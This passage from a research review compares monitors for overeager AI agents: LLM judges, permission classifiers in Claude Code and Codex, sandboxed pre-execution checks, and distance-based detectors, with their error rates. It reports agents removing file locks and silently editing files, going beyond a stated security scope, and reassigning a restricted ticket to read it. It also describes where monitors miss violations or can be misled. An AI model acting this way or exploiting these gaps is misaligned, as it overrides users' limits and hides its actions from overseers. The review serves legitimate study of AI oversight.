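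The average overall score was 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven in ten runs scored 1. Some runs scored low because the agent never came across a temptation such as the colleague's login.

A run can score low even when the agent tries to get round a restriction. A narrower judge, which checked only for the behaviour under test, found that agents tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of every 100 locked-file runs, yet those runs averaged less than 1.8 on the 10-point scale. GPT-5.6 Terra's highest-scoring run scored 4, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 would have missed every bypass by this model. In that run, the agent recognised the lock as deliberate, removed it, edited the file and never told the user. An agent might reasonably take an unexplained lock for a mistake, though. When the project's instructions prohibited changing locked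 files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs.

The paper doesn't report how deviation and consequence are related. It gives one overeagerness score per model, so the results don't show how often a large deviation did little damage. Any correlation would also come partly from the scoring rules, because a run with a deviation of 1 automatically gets a consequence of 1, and silence about an action with a consequence of 5 or more adds a point to the deviation score.

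No one checked these two scores by hand either. The manual check covered 30 audits and only the narrow judges. A person could reach a verdict on 28 and agreed with the judge on 25. In the other three, the agent had answered a question but also edited comments or documents. The judge counted those edits as acting without permission, but the person did not. Lim and Neo say the person misread the rule, but many overseers would probably excuse the edits too.

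### Security tests with forbidden shortcuts

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 simulated security assignments in which they can reach the goal only by breaking a stated limit. Reaching the goal therefore proves a violation, but an agent that fails may also have broken the limit.

Eight models made 1,440 runs with a stated scope. The outcome check proved 227 violations. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 then read the unsuccessful runs and found 331 more. In 46 of these, the agent obtained the secret but did not submit it, and in the other 285 it went outside the scope without finding the secret.

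Some of the 331 are probably false alarms. An expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 of the unsuccessful runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and found none in the cleared runs. At that rate, about 238 of the 331 would be real, which is still more than the outcome check found. However, a sample of 50 cleared runs is too small to rule out missed violations in up to about 6% of the runs the judge cleared.

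In one published run, an agent was trying to read a restricted support ticket. It read the documentation, tried the permitted routes and was refused. At step 22 of 26, it used an internal function to reassign the ticket to itself, and then read it. This version of the task set no limits, so the call was allowed, but the same call is a violation in the version with a stated scope. The run's distance from any plan or log would be identical in both versions, and one extra call in 26 adds only 0.04 to a normalised edit distance.

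### Expert labels for individual calls

In a companion paper, *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five professional security testers labeled all 4,897 calls in 100 runs of these tasks. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls, or about 380, were violations. The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of calls, but most calls were plainly acceptable, and the roughly 580 calls they disagreed about outnumbered the violations. Corrected for chance, their agreement was κ = 0.64.

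Eight models then judged each call before seeing its result, with different amounts of context. The table shows a selection of the results. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and the share of calls flagged.

| Judge | What it read besides the call | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General rules | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | $0.79 |
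| GLM-5.2 | Rules and the user's request | 79% | 9.8% | 40% | $1.38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Rules, request and earlier calls | 87% | 7.2% | 50% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | The whole record so far | 86% | 6.4% | 53% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rules and the user's request | 94% | 12.5% | 39% | $4.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rules and the user's request | 81% | 9.2% | 42% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The whole record so far | 44% | 2.6% | 58% | $8.07 |

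Seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing when they did not have the user's request. Each assignment had its own limits, which no general rule could have included.

Beyond that, more context didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed far more violations when it could read the whole record, including the agent's reasoning. Anthropic saw something similar when it built Claude Code's permission classifier, which decides whether an action may go ahead. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of what it was doing influenced the verdict.

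Experts aren't a perfect standard either. The average expert had an F1 of 0.78 when scored against the majority of the other four. The best judge, GLM-5.2 given the whole record, reached 0.66.

### Permission classifiers in everyday use

By November 2026, Anthropic's classifier was on by default in interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent's arguments and text planted in web pages can't reach it directly.

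Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

An outside test produced much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. While handling these requests, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third never reached the classifier, because the product allowed edits to the project's own files without a check. Overall, the system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

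Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between these results and Anthropic's figures to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the code and data it protects.

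OpenAI's Codex has a similar judge, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely, so it can't catch anything harmful that the agent does inside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The judge approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, so its false alarm rate on these was at most 0.9%. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

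These judges mainly replace a person clicking "approve", who may not be paying much attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed constant. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers might be more careful with their own projects.

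Anthropic's review of flagged real sessions supports the same conclusion. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Checking what a command really does

A judge that reads only a command has to guess its effects. The same command to clear out old files might delete temporary copies in one project and the only copy of the source code in another, depending on a script it runs.

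*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that deals with this by running each command in a sandbox first. Caper records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A judge compares this record with the user's task and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

On 682 programming tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. In a second test of 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. The researchers also made a harmless version of each of these 102 tasks, with the same request and command, and Caper blocked about one of them. A comparison of tool calls would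 give the harmless and dangerous versions of a task the same distance.

The method works only for effects that stay on the computer. Nobody can send the email in Run B as a trial and then take it back. Caper disconnects the sandbox from the internet and reports the attempted connection, so the judge would still have to decide from the address whether the message was authorised.

### Comparing the error rates

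The table lists these judges alongside Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis, which compare a run with its task or with past runs. The last column is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, a ratio that doesn't depend directly on prevalence.

| Monitor | What it judges | Bad cases in the test | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | Runs | Steps that GPT-5 inserted | 91% | 4.9% | 19 |
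| TraceAegis, clinic | Runs | Cases the researchers designed | 96% | 3.3% | 29 |
| ScopeBench's judge, expert review | Runs | Violations of a stated scope | 100% | 9.5% | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 with request and earlier calls | Calls | Violations of a stated scope | 87% | 7.2% | 12 |
| Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic's data | Calls | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| Claude Code's classifier, outside test | Calls | Actions on ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% | 0.9 |
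| Codex's judge | Requests to leave the sandbox | Synthetic overeager actions | 90% | at most 0.9% | at least 100 |

The ratio for Claude Code's classifier falls from about 200 to 0.9 when the test changes. That drop is far larger than any difference between the judges and the two detectors, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is better.

Trajectory Guard's false alarm rate is per run, while the classifier's is per call. If the classifier's errors are independent, it would wrongly interrupt a larger share of acceptable runs than Trajectory Guard would once runs were longer than about 12 calls. But an interruption from the classifier is usually minor, because the agent gets a reason and can try another way.

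The share of violations also depends on whether calls or whole runs are counted. In ScopeJudge, 7.7% of calls were violations, but in 74 of the 100 runs, most experts found enough evidence of a violation to count the whole run as one.

The two detectors probably also had easier tests, because many of the artificial errors didn't belong in the sequence, unlike a scope violation that helps the agent reach its goal. Advani's comparison of Trajectory Guard with older judges has the same limitation.

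The case for judges therefore rests mainly on the information they can use. When only the user's request makes a call unauthorised, a monitor that ignores the request can't detect the violation. Researchers could compare judges and distances directly, because the ScopeJudge runs and labels are public. They could calculate each run's distance from acceptable runs of the same task and see how many of the labelled violations that distance detects.

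### Weaknesses of judges

At $3.22 per 1,000 calls, checking an average ScopeJudge run of 49 calls costs about 16 cents. ScopeBench's judge, which reads a whole run afterwards, costs about 23 cents per run, and computing an edit distance costs almost nothing. Checking each call also makes the agent wait for a verdict. If each verdict takes 0.6 seconds, a 50-call run takes 30 seconds longer, which matters little overnight but could irritate a user who is waiting for the result.

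Caldwell and colleagues ran each ScopeJudge configuration only once, so their results don't show how often a judge would give different verdicts on the same call. But the fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity from 81% to 44% shows that a verdict can depend on how much of the record the judge is given. Judges also disagree with people most where people disagree with each other. On 100 expert-labelled runs, ScopeBench's judge wrongly flagged nine of the 26 acceptable ones. For eight of those nine, at least one expert had also flagged the run.

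Unlike a distance formula, a judge can be persuaded. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where Codex's judge could be misled into approving a command. ScopeJudge didn't test for manipulation, although the judges that read tool results or the agent's reasoning are the most exposed to it.

Judges seem to depend on a stated scope. The ScopeBench and ScopeJudge tasks specified what was forbidden. Ji and colleagues' requests left part of it unstated, and Claude Code's classifier did no better than chance on them. Agents also overstep more often when the scope is unstated, so judges may be least reliable in the cases where overseers most need them.

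### Using distance to choose what a judge reads

A cheap distance could reduce the cost by selecting which calls or runs go to the judge. Checking a million calls with GLM-5.2 would cost about $3,200, and checking only the most unusual tenth would cost about $320. However, any violations the distance didn't select would be missed. If the distance selected 60% of the violations and the judge caught 87% of those, the two together would catch 52%. A distance that compared only tool names would never send Run B to the judge.

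Claude Code and Codex already choose which actions to send to their judges, based on what an action could affect rather than how unusual it is. Claude Code lets searches and ordinary edits through and checks most other actions, while Codex checks whatever leaves the sandbox. This works for the invoice example, where a rule that always sends emails and deletions to the judge would cover Runs B and C without sending it Run A. It fails when a supposedly safe kind of action does the damage. In Ji and colleagues' clean-up tasks, when the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited files that record a system's state, and Claude Code missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

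Distance might help with those exempt actions. An edit to a file that no past run had touched could go to the judge, while familiar edits went through without review. Distance could also point a judge to the unusual parts of a long record, since Sun and colleagues found that models cite the right evidence less often as records get longer. These studies tested neither use, and both would miss an agent that oversteps in the same way every week. An overseer who tried them would also need to send the judge a random sample of ordinary-looking calls to find out what the distance missed.
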